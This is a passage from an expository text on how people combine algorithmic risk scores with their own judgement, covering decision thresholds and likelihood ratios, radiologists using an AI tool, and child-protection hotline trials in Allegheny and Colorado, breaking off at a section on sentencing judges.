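With the county's costs, C = 1 and M = 4, this gives the familiar threshold of 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent.

Doctors use the same method to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formula, in which M is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease. For the hotline, then, M is the harm that an investigation would prevent. If investigations prevent only half of the harm, M falls from 4 to 2 and the threshold rises to 33 per cent. The band's 30 per cent would then be below the threshold, so an investigation would be justified only if the worker's note raised the estimate.

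The formula can also be used backwards, to find the relative harm of the two mistakes that a threshold implies. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of treating every patient with a risk of 5 per cent or more, which makes sense if an untreated disease is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. A supervisor who investigates only when the risk is above 50 per cent is treating the two mistakes as equally bad, even if she does not believe they are.

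People's stated thresholds can be far from the ones their own estimates imply. De Rooij and colleagues review a study in which 28 health professionals in Rwanda put the threshold for treating tuberculosis at 52.5 per cent, while the formula gave 2.7 to 11.9 per cent. In a study of 242 professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the stated threshold was 25 per cent and the calculated ones were 2.0 to 5.9 per cent. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about a death caused by their treatment than about a death from a disease they left untreated. Including cost and regret in the formula raised the Rwandan threshold from 2.8 to 11.9 per cent but did not raise the threshold in the larger study.

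### Updating the risk with a likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often an expert gives a certain opinion when the outcome will occur as when it will not. Suppose that, among past families in this band, the worker wrote "no concern" about 30 per cent of those where a child later came to harm and 60 per cent of those where no child did. Her note has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean the note was no evidence either way, and a ratio above 1 would mean it pointed towards harm.

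The update uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

1. A risk of 30 per cent gives odds of 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429.
2. Multiplying by the ratio gives 0.429 × 0.5 = 0.214.
3. Converting back gives a risk of 0.214 / 1.214, or about 18 per cent.

This is below the 20 per cent threshold, so the supervisor should close the call if these figures are right.

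Counting families gives the same answer. Of 100 families in the band, 30 will have a child harmed, and the worker writes "no concern" about 9 of them. She also writes it about 42 of the other 70. In total, she writes "no concern" about 51 families, of whom 9 (18 per cent) will have a child harmed. Of the 49 families she worries about, 21 (43 per cent) will have a child harmed.

Using her notes lowers the county's total cost by only about 9 per cent, although they halve the odds for the families she considers safe. Investigating all 100 families means 70 needless investigations, at a total cost of 70. Investigating only the 49 means 28 needless investigations and 9 missed harms, at a total cost of 28 + 36 = 64. The county would have prevented those nine harms if it had investigated everyone.

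### How the hidden error comes to matter

With 100 past families in the band, sampling error alone leaves a range of 22 to 40 per cent for the band's rate. Before the worker gave her opinion, the supervisor could ignore that uncertainty because the whole range lay above 20 per cent. If the ratio is 0.5, the family's risk is about 12 per cent at the bottom of the range, where the supervisor should close the call, and about 25 per cent at the top, where she should investigate.

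She can also work out how strong the note would have to be to justify an override:

break-even ratio = threshold odds / odds from the score

The threshold odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. A band rate of 30 per cent gives odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.429, so the break-even ratio is 0.25 / 0.429, or about 0.58. The note justifies closing the call only if its ratio is below that.

| Band's true rate | Risk if the ratio is 0.3 | Risk if the ratio is 0.5 | Risk if the ratio is 0.8 | Break-even ratio |
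|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 8% | 12% | 18% | 0.89 |
| 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% | 0.58 |
| 40% | 17% | 25% | 35% | 0.38 |

At a rate of 22 per cent, even a weak "no concern" note justifies closing the call. At 40 per cent, the note justifies closing it only if the worker writes "no concern" less than 0.38 times as often about families where harm follows as about other families.

If the supervisor has to decide at once, 30 per cent is still her best estimate of the band's rate. With a ratio of 0.5, closing the call has an expected loss of 4 × 0.18 = 0.71, against 0.82 for investigating, so closing is slightly better. But a more precise band rate would now be useful, because she should investigate if the county found more past cases and they showed a rate above one-third.

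### When nobody knows the ratio

Few agencies have measured how informative their workers' opinions are, so the supervisor will usually have to try a range of ratios. In the invented record of the worker's 100 earlier calls, she wrote "no immediate concern" about 6 of the 30 families that had a child placed and 34 of the other 70, which gives a ratio of 0.41. But even if the band's placement rate is exactly 30 per cent, the rate among those 40 families is uncertain enough that the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.96. That range includes 0.58, so 100 calls are too few to show whether the ratio is above or below it.

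For many families, she does not need to know the ratio. If the band's rate were 60 per cent, the break-even ratio would be 0.17, and few three-word notes could be that informative. If the rate were 10 per cent, the family would already be below the threshold, so a reassuring note could not change the decision.

When the plausible ratios fall on both sides of the break-even point, more information may help. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives doctors two risk thresholds for deciding whether to run a test before choosing treatment. Testing is useful only when the risk lies between them, because below the lower threshold even a positive result would leave the risk too low to justify treatment, and above the upper one even a negative result would leave it high enough to treat. Even between the thresholds, a test may not be worth doing if it is expensive or dangerous.

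Suppose the supervisor can telephone a clinic nurse who sees the baby regularly. The nurse reports a worry about 60 per cent of families where harm follows and 20 per cent of the others. A worry has a ratio of 3, and no worry has a ratio of 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.5. The lower threshold has odds of 0.25 / 3, a risk of about 8 per cent, and the upper one has odds of 0.25 / 0.5, a risk of 33 per cent. The family's risk after the worker's note was 12, 18 or 25 per cent, depending on the band's true rate, and all three figures lie between these thresholds. If the nurse is worried, they rise to 30, 39 and 50 per cent, and the supervisor should investigate. If she is not, they fall to 7, 10 and 14 per cent, and the supervisor should close the call. The supervisor can therefore decide from the nurse's answer without knowing the band's exact rate, provided that the nurse has not simply heard the same things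 as the worker.

If no such fact is available, the supervisor can choose the action that is easier to reverse. For example, she could send a family-support worker this week and decide later whether to open a formal investigation. She should not count the fact that harm to a child may be permanent a second time, since that is presumably one reason why the county already counts a missed harm as four times as bad. A reversible step has an extra advantage only if it gives her time to learn something that could change her mind.

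### Information that both sides share

The update from 30 to 18 per cent assumed that the worker's note distinguishes safer families from riskier ones *within the band*. A ratio calculated from all the hotline's calls could be misleading. Suppose she writes "no concern" mainly when a family has no earlier reports. Her notes would distinguish safer families quite well across all calls, but the tool already uses earlier reports, and families without them tend to be in lower bands. Applying the ratio from all calls to the band's rate would count the absence of earlier reports twice.

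Within the band, her notes might be much less informative. If she writes "no concern" about 40 per cent of the families where harm follows and 50 per cent of the others, the ratio is 0.8. The risk then falls only from 30 to about 26 per cent, and the supervisor should still investigate. The county should therefore calculate the ratio from families with the same or nearly the same score. It should also use only notes that the worker wrote before seeing the score, and count the same outcome that the tool predicts.

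Double counting can also make agreement look too convincing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a tool each flag 70 per cent of the people who have it and 1 per cent of those who do not. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5 per cent. If the two judge from separate evidence, a second flag raises it to 83.1 per cent. But if the tool flags a patient because of the same shadow on an X-ray that the doctor noticed, the probability stays close to 6.5 per cent.

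Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the tool's information that the person already has. They then model what happens when the person treats all of it as new. With little overlap, the tool's advice improves her decisions. With moderate overlap, a weak tool makes them worse, although a strong one can still help. When nearly all the information is shared, either the person or the tool should decide alone. These results are not based on observed decisions, so a county cannot use them to determine how much overlap is too much. But they suggest that even an experienced worker adds little if she mostly repeats what is in the database.

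### Radiologists with a second opinion from a tool

The best evidence on how professionals combine a score with their own judgement comes from an experiment with 227 radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The radiologists looked at chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history and the predictions of an AI tool, which had used only the X-ray. They scored the answers against the average view of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

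The tool had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 per cent closer to the tool's, but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent, so it gave them useful information that the tool lacked. The tool's predictions helped when they put the probability of an abnormality near zero, and did harm when they put it in the middle of the range.

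To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source:

log(final odds) = b × log(tool's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

Someone who correctly combined the tool's prediction with her own view would give each a weight of 1, and would use the tool's likelihood ratio among cases that look the same to her. The radiologists gave the tool a weight of 0.26 and their own view a weight of 0.88. They also treated the tool's prediction as entirely new evidence, although it came from an X-ray they had already read.

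Suppose a radiologist puts the risk at 20 per cent and the tool's prediction has a ratio of 4. If all the tool's evidence is new to her, she should move to 50 per cent, but these weights take her only to about 30. If she has already seen most of that evidence and the correct ratio is 1.1, she should move to about 22 per cent, but the weights still take her to about 30. Giving the tool more weight would move her closer to the correct figure in the first case and further from it in the second.

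In 23 per cent of readings, treating the tool's evidence as new would push a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. In those readings, the radiologists' average error rose by 0.042 when they saw the prediction, compared with an overall average error of 0.22. The researchers concluded that for most patients either the tool or the radiologist should decide alone. That advice depends on how these radiologists used this tool, and might change with better training. It also assumes that the tool outperforms most of the staff, which a county would have to establish for its own hotline.

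*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that people gave the AI too little weight. But Green and Chen's online participants gave a risk score more weight than their own judgement. A supervisor therefore can't assume that her staff will favour either the score or their own judgement.

The weight experts give a score can also change with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced a tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned when the tool was reliable, or they may just have stopped questioning its results. Patient mortality did not change, which is some reassurance,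 but the increase in agreement does not show that diagnosis improved.

### Whether combinations beat the better of the two

An agency that already has a good tool needs to know whether adding a person's judgement improves on it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results are spread), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. In tasks that involved choosing between set options, as the supervisor does, the shortfall was 0.27.

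The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One of the pooled studies found both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

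Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. This would explain the pattern, but the pooled results are not a direct test of it.

These averages are weaker evidence against combining the score and the opinion than they seem. Researchers identified the better of the two after measuring both, which an agency cannot do if it has never tested its workers. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision, usually by weighing the AI's advice informally, so the results are little guide to combining the two with a formula. In the radiology experiment, a formula that used both the tool's prediction and the radiologist's opinion had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the tool alone. A county could do the same with a worker's recorded opinion, although workers might exaggerate their concerns if they knew how the county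 used them.

The pattern has persisted with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read later studies of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The review adds little direct evidence about a hotline, because it excluded simple predictive models, and so most risk scores, and because Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. It found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. On the hotline, the worker could find out who lives in the house and leave the tool to weigh the county's records.

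Feedback on outcomes may matter too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in studies where participants learned how cases ended. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with gains when participants also got this feedback and with losses when they did not. Other differences between the studies may explain these results, but people plausibly need to see outcomes before they can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

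### Whether the arithmetic gives guesses a false precision

A critic could object that the calculation has the same fault as the hotline screen. It produces a figure of 17.6 per cent from a band rate with a wide range, a cost ratio that officials chose and a likelihood ratio that nobody has measured. An inquiry might mistake that figure for a measurement. A supervisor could also pick whatever likelihood ratio gives the answer she wants, much as some prison staff adjusted individual ratings to reach the total they thought right.

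The objection is a good reason to leave 17.6 per cent out of the file, but a weaker reason to avoid the calculation, because the supervisor has to guess either way. If she accepts the 30 per cent and the county's costs, and closes the call because of the note, she is assuming a likelihood ratio below 0.58, even if she never calculates it. In a 1975 paper, Pauker and Kassirer presented the treatment threshold partly as a way to analyse how "soft" clinical data affect a decision. The worker's impression of a phone call is similarly soft data.

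The calculation also shows which guesses affect the decision. Without the note, the supervisor should investigate at a 30 per cent risk as long as a missed harm is more than 2.3 times as bad as a needless investigation, so the county's figure of four could be well off without changing her decision. With the note and a ratio of 0.5, she should investigate only if a missed harm is more than about 4.7 times as bad, so changing the county's figure from four to five would reverse her decision. She may find it easier to defend closing the call if she records that the decision depends on the note being strong evidence and on the county's figure, and gives her reasons for relying on each.

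## When child-protection workers follow or override a score

Hotline workers rarely calculate a likelihood ratio before deciding whether to investigate, but researchers have observed how they use scores through a software fault in Allegheny County, three randomised trials and recordings of team meetings in Colorado. The online experiments could not reproduce the conditions in these studies, where professionals made decisions about real families and often had information that the tool lacked.

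### The first Allegheny tool

Allegheny's first tool gave each child two scores from 1 to 20, one for the risk of placement in care and one for the risk of a second report, and the screen showed the highest of all the children's scores. If a girl scored 17 for placement and 15 for a second report, and her brother scored 9 and 12, the worker saw 17. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen also showed a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report. The flag did not depend on the second-report scores, so a family that people kept reporting could have a 20 on the screen and no flag.

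Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, explain that workers took the call and entered the details before the tool produced a score. They could also search the county's database for everyone involved. The whole task took 25 to 35 minutes on average, so workers had usually heard a good deal about the family before they saw the score.

The second version replaced this one in December 2018, according to Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explained in 2024 that the county dropped the second-report score because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

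### A fault that put wrong scores on the screen

For more than two years, the tool received some wrong inputs. When it searched the county's records during a call, the search sometimes returned zero for values that were not zero, so the formula might count no earlier reports for a parent who had three. Workers did not know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019, according to Cheng and Chouldechova.

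De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study whether workers follow a score when it is wrong. For decisions made from August 2016 to December 2017, they recalculated each score with corrected inputs and compared it with the score shown to the worker. The two were usually the same or close. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation, because workers had no choice about those.

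| What the worker saw | Which reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score correct or too high | About 30% |
| Mandatory flag | All reports with a flag | 66% |
| Mandatory flag | Reports that should not have had one | 57% |

Workers investigated about twice the share of reports in the first row, where the families' scores were too low, as in the second. If they had relied only on the screen, the two shares would have been the same. They seem to have had good reason, because investigators opened a case for services in more than half of the investigations in the first row and in 15 per cent of those in the second. For every 100 reports, at least 30 families in the first row and about 5 in the second received services.

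The same figures suggest that workers may not have corrected enough for the low scores. If they had corrected fully, an investigation of a borderline family would have been equally likely to find a need for services in either group. The large gap in the averages is only weak evidence that they should have investigated more of the first group and fewer of the second. Averages are a poor guide to borderline families. Workers left alone about 40 of every 100 families in the first group, and nobody knows how many of those needed help.

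The evidence on mandatory flags is weaker. Workers did not follow the flag automatically, since they closed about a third of flagged reports even though they needed approval to do so. They also investigated a smaller share of the wrongly flagged families, at 57 per cent, but the nine-point difference could easily be chance. A later analysis found only 41 such families, so Wilson's formula gives a range of 42 to 71 per cent for that rate.

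### The 2022 reanalysis

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied the fault again in a 2022 paper with the same main title as the first, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They used a regression to compare families with the same recalculated score, allowing for the type of allegation, the month and the worker who took the call.

The tool changed whom the county investigated, mostly at the top of the scale. Workers investigated 65 per cent of the families that would have qualified for a flag before the tool arrived, and 77 per cent of those that qualified afterwards. The share for other families fell from 61 to 49 per cent. The 2020 paper gives lower figures for the families that qualified for a flag, 58 and 71 per cent, but a similar rise.

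When the screen showed too low a score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as for families with the same recalculated score and no error. The odds would have been equal if workers had corrected the error perfectly, and lower if they had trusted the screen. The difference probably arose because the error affected families with particular kinds of history, who seem to have been in more danger than even the recalculated score indicated. Once investigated, these families had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an earlier case reopened.

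For wrongly flagged families, by contrast, the flag was associated with about 2.4 times the odds of an investigation, and these investigations led to services or a reopened case less often than similar investigations did. Automation bias would produce this pattern. With 41 families, neither estimate met the team's strict 1 per cent standard for statistical significance, so Fogliato and colleagues describe the bias as slight.

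The approval rule is a plausible cause. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a flag, but they could send an investigator to an unflagged family without asking anyone. Such a rule should reduce missed harms and increase needless investigations. A county that considers a missed harm four times as bad as a needless investigation might want that, but it should not treat a high investigation rate among flagged families as evidence that the flags are accurate.

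### Why the recalculated score is not the truth

The recalculated score is the one the tool should have shown, had its inputs been correct. Even then, the tool would have predicted second reports and placements rather than harm, and it would still have been wrong about many families. A worker whose decision matched the recalculated score was therefore not necessarily right.

The recalculation also used some information that nobody had on the day of the call. For example, the person the county identified as the likely abuser sometimes changed as a case developed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes had little effect on most scores, but because of them the recalculated score is not always a fair test of what a worker could have known.

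Services are a better measure of whether an investigation was worthwhile, but they are known only for families that workers chose to investigate. An investigator may also open a case partly because of the family's history, which the tool uses too.

Workers could correct for an error in the score without noticing it. The county's database still held the right figures, so a worker who looked up the parent with three earlier reports would have seen all three. She also had the caller's account. If she relied on these and hardly looked at the score, her decisions would agree better with the recalculated score than with the one on her screen. The study is good evidence that workers kept using other information, but not that they could recognise a bad score.

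### Three randomised trials

A software fault is a poor substitute for an experiment because the families it affects differ from the rest. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign whether workers see a score and can then compare what happens to the families. Three teams have run such trials in American child protection.

| | A large Colorado county | Northampton County | Douglas County, Colorado |
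|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A team of about five, unanimously | A supervisor | A team, by consensus |
| What they saw | A score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the highest emphasised and the chance of placement in a corner | A risk score beside the usual case records | A score from 1 to 20 on a dial, with a chart of placement rates |
| What they had done first | Heard the full allegation | – | Discussed the case and reached a first view |

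The trial in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) ran in the large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Each household was randomly assigned to one of two groups when it was first reported, and it stayed in that group for any later reports. In one group, teams could look up the score, and their notes suggest that they did so in at least 73 per cent of cases. In the other group, the screen showed no score.

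The teams knew that the tool did not use the current allegation. A score of 20 meant a 48 per cent chance of placement within two years and a score of 15 meant 14 per cent. The screen displayed these percentages, but the teams seem to have discussed only the scores.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which do not depend on what the agency decided to record. They counted six kinds of visit that research has linked to abuse or neglect:

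| Hospital visits per child | Without the tool | Change with the tool | 95% range for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −0.069 (−13%) | −0.153 to +0.015 |
| Admissions with an injury | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | −0.071 to +0.003 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −0.016 (−12%) | −0.049 to +0.017 |
| Visits linked to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −0.034 (−44%) | −0.069 to +0.001 |
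| Visits for assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −0.005 (−34%) | −0.012 to +0.002 |
| Visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment | 0.012 | −0.002 (−16%) | −0.009 to +0.005 |

All six kinds of visit became less frequent, but every range, calculated from the published standard errors, includes zero. Injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, with a range from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of 2 per cent. The six declines are also not independent evidence, because a single visit can count in several rows.

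Grimon and Mills converted the six counts to a common scale and averaged them into an index. On this index, children were 0.05 standard deviations better off when the team could see the score, with a range of about 0.001 to 0.10. For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations worse than the others. The share of children in the worst 1 per cent of the index fell from about 1.5 to 0.6 per cent. This result is statistically much clearer, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. They had chosen the six kinds of visit beforehand, but not the index.

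The result is promising but fragile. Eleven per cent of the children assigned to the tool had no score because the tool was temporarily unavailable, and they did about as well as children in the group without it, as one would expect if the score itself made the difference. But the main result only just passes the usual test of significance, and the tool had no detectable effect on later reports or placements. The study is also part of a research programme led by two people who develop such tools, so a repeat by an unconnected team would be valuable.

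The Northampton trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found that supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services. Little changed for children at lower risk, and fewer maltreatment reports followed. The drop in reports may reflect less maltreatment. Some of it could also come from the placements themselves, whether or not the children needed them, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might have reported.

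Of the trials, the one Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran in Douglas County found the least. Grimon and Mills report that discussions became slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but that the trial could not detect effects on what later happened to the children. Covid disrupted the trial. It also randomly assigned teams to the tool each day, so a family that came back could move from one group to the other, which made the groups less distinct. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that workers with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk families and no more likely to leave low-risk ones alone.

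### How workers talked about the scores

The Douglas County researchers also filmed team meetings soon after the tool was introduced. Eiermann and colleagues had usable recordings of 41 meetings, in which workers discussed 207 reports for about 12 minutes each. The teams that could see a score were chosen at random, and they looked at it only after discussing the case.

Scores near the middle of the scale had almost no influence. One team was unsure about a complicated report, and seeing an 8 did not help. A worker who saw a 12 said, "That's a very neutral number for me." The team had to choose between investigating and closing the report, and a middling score did not favor either choice. They could have used the placement rates on the screen to set a threshold for action, but nobody on the recordings did.

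Workers paid more attention to very high and very low scores. When a score agreed with their decision, they took it as confirmation, and Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. This is a weakness of looking at the score last, because a team that has missed something important may be reassured by a score that doesn't reflect it either.

When the score and the team disagreed, workers usually gave reasons to discount the score. They said the tool relied too heavily on the past or gave too much weight to facts such as a parent's drinking. They also pointed to things it could not take into account, such as which parent the child was living with. In four cases they closed the report because the family was already in contact with social workers or a parent had been referred to a substance-abuse counsellor. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because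 the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns.

Some of these explanations were sound, because the tool did not include the current allegation and old records would not show a new step-parent. But workers also misunderstood the tool. Several expected a high score when a parent had a criminal record, although the Douglas County tool did not use criminal records. A worker who overrides a high score because she attributes it to an old conviction would therefore be mistaken about what produced it. Workers had received three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials.

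Teams changed their minds in only two of the recorded cases. A score of 16 led one team to investigate possible physical abuse after it had decided to close the report. A score of 20 led another to alert colleagues who were already looking into the same family. Across all the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between scores and decisions. This is a weak test, because with only 207 reports the data are consistent with anything from a fall of more than half to a rise of about 80 per cent in the odds of an investigation for every ten points on the scale.

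The recordings do not show whether the teams were right, because the study did not track what happened to the children. A team that closed a report despite a score of 19 may have noticed something decisive or made a serious mistake, and the transcript would be much the same in either case.

### Why the results differ

The two Colorado trials had more similar results than their headline findings suggest, because the score did little in either county to steer teams towards high-scoring families. Teams in Douglas County became only slightly more likely to investigate these families, and teams in the large county became no more likely to do so. The total number of investigations in the large county did not change either. Grimon and Mills nevertheless found that teams with the tool chose different families to investigate. With the tool, the children who were not investigated later suffered less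 harm (by 0.06 standard deviations), and investigators found injuries in about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent without it.

The score may have helped by changing what teams talked about. The notes of teams with the tool referred more often to custody, siblings and time (with words such as "prior" and "new"), each by about four percentage points. A team that sees a high score may ask what is different this time, and the answer may be more useful than the score. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those that took a long time to discuss or whose notes recorded uncertainty.

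That explanation would also fit the modest results in Douglas County. Teams there had already reached a view when they looked at the score, so it had less discussion left to influence. Teams in the large county saw the score after hearing the allegation and before deliberating. Nobody has compared the two orders directly in child protection, and the trials differed in other ways, so this remains a guess. It does suggest that asking workers to commit to an opinion before they see a score makes that opinion more independent but may lead them to use the score less.

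Northampton differs because the score was used to decide which cases needed closer attention, and a supervisor could act alone on a high score, without persuading four colleagues. The trials also used different measures of success. Grimon and Mills found fewer hospital visits but no clear change in later reports, while Baron and colleagues counted later reports.

A score's effect on decisions may also fade. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, only teams meeting in the morning could see the score. They estimated from about 130,000 records that the tool led teams to investigate somewhat fewer low-risk families but made no difference for higher-risk ones, and that the effect weakened over time. This was not a randomised trial, and morning and afternoon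 meetings may have come to differ for other reasons. Still, a county that measures a tool's effect in its first few months may overestimate it.

### Experience and race

Some of Allegheny's call screeners had worked for years without a score, while others had always had one. Cheng and Chouldechova counted workers as senior if they had handled at least 300 reports before Allegheny adopted the tool and at least 300 afterwards. Senior workers investigated far more families than newer staff, even when the score and the facts of the case were similar, and newer staff followed the score more closely.

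The seniors may have been more cautious rather than better judges, and a county that investigates more families will find more harm but also needlessly frighten more parents. Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that seniors handled the faulty scores better. But newer workers follow the tool more closely, so their opinions may be less useful as a check on it. As older staff leave, workers will agree with the score more often, and their agreement may be weaker evidence that the score is right.

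Race raises a separate question, which is whether workers depart from scores in a way that harms one group. Fogliato and colleagues compared Allegheny's decisions with an imaginary system that investigated the highest-scoring families automatically and kept the number of investigations the same:

| Share of reports investigated | At least one black child | No black child | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
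| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

The racial gap stayed the same when workers used the tool, but would have widened if decisions had been automatic. The pattern was similar for poorer neighbourhoods. Workers using the tool investigated 58 per cent of reports from poorer areas and 57 per cent of the others. Automatic decisions would have led to investigations of 65 and 54 per cent. Workers do not seem to have followed the score more readily for one race than for the other. The racial gap was smaller than it would have been under automatic decisions because workers also used information outside the score.

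Cheng and Chouldechova attribute the remaining racial gap to other differences between the reports, including how often the scoring fault affected them. This is somewhat reassuring about the workers, but it does not settle whether the reports were fair. If neighbours and teachers report black families more readily, the disparity begins before a worker takes the call, and the county's records will reflect it.

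Other findings are more favourable to the tools. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, a study by Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Rittenhouse found that Allegheny's tool reduced racial gaps in investigations and removals. Two of the study's three authors disclose that they had built the tool. In Northampton, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

In the large Colorado county, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a child with a below-average score if the child was black. With the tool, the difference almost disappeared. But only 170 children in the trial were black, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. These numbers are too small to promise the same result elsewhere, though the finding is a good reason to repeat the study somewhere with more black families.

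### When overrides corrected errors

The fault lay between the database and the tool, so Allegheny's workers could make up for it by searching the database, which still held the right history. If the database itself had been wrong, searching it would not have helped. In the running case, if a parent was jailed in a neighbouring county, both the tool and the worker's search would miss it. She would learn of it only if the caller mentioned it or she telephoned someone who knew. Before relying on a worker to catch errors, a county should therefore ask whether she has a source of information that the tool does not use.

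She also has to know how to use that source. Many of the workers in the 2020 study had learned to read raw records before any score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think this helped. They also point out that the screen did not show the score's inputs. If it had listed "earlier reports: 0", a worker might have noticed the mistake, or she might have believed the zero and never opened the database.

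Workers corrected scores that were too low more successfully than scores that were too high. A missed earlier report is easy to see in the records, and workers didn't need permission to add an investigation. To overrule a high score, a worker had to decide that the danger was less than it looked and, in flagged cases, also convince a supervisor. An agency that wants workers to correct both kinds of error has to take their good reasons for closing a report as seriously as their concerns.

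Workers often depart from a score for reasons other than correcting its estimate of risk. The large Colorado county had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child had no history and a score of 1. It could not justify investigating a family with a long history and a score of 20 if the new call described nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. In both cases, the worker would be right to depart from the score even if it estimated the risk of placement well.

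The best evidence on overriding very high scores comes from children in that county who scored 20 but whom the teams did not investigate. When the teams worked without the tool, these children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When the teams could see the score and still did not investigate, the figure was about 0.1. The difference could be chance (p = 0.07), but it suggests that with the tool, the teams chose more carefully which high-risk families to leave alone.

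Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the tool's favour, that no child would have been worse off for missing an investigation that workers had carried out. Even so, automatic decisions did no better than teams that could see the score. Requiring teams to investigate every child who scored 20 would have helped little, because the children with that score whom they still weren't investigating had only slightly more harm than average.

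## When judges, lawyers and admissions officers follow or override a score

A hotline supervisor usually overrides a score because she thinks the danger is greater or smaller than the tool estimates, or because the law requires it. A judge often has other reasons. She may agree that a 19-year-old man is likely to reoffend and still keep him out of prison, because she thinks people that young are less to blame. Her override doesn't mean she has noticed an error in the score.

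A judge can override a score by applying a different action threshold or by revising the estimate of risk. Suppose a score gives two defendants, aged 40 and 19, a 30 per cent risk of a new offence, and a judge considers a new offence four times as bad as a needless prison term. Her threshold is 20 per cent, as on the hotline, so she would imprison both men. If she thinks a needless term does three times as much harm to the younger man, her threshold for him rises to 3/(3 + 4), or 43 per cent, and she releases him without disputing the score. Another judge might keep the 20 per cent threshold but release him because he has left the gang he used to steal with, which lowers her estimate of his risk to 15 per cent. Later convictions over many cases can show whether such estimates are accurate, but not whether 43 per cent is the right threshold.

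### Leniency towards young defendants in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for non-violent felonies such as drug offences, theft and fraud. The state wanted judges to divert low-risk offenders from jail and prison, so the guidelines recommended another punishment for anyone who scored below a cut-off. Judges could ignore the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the score, but with no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration.

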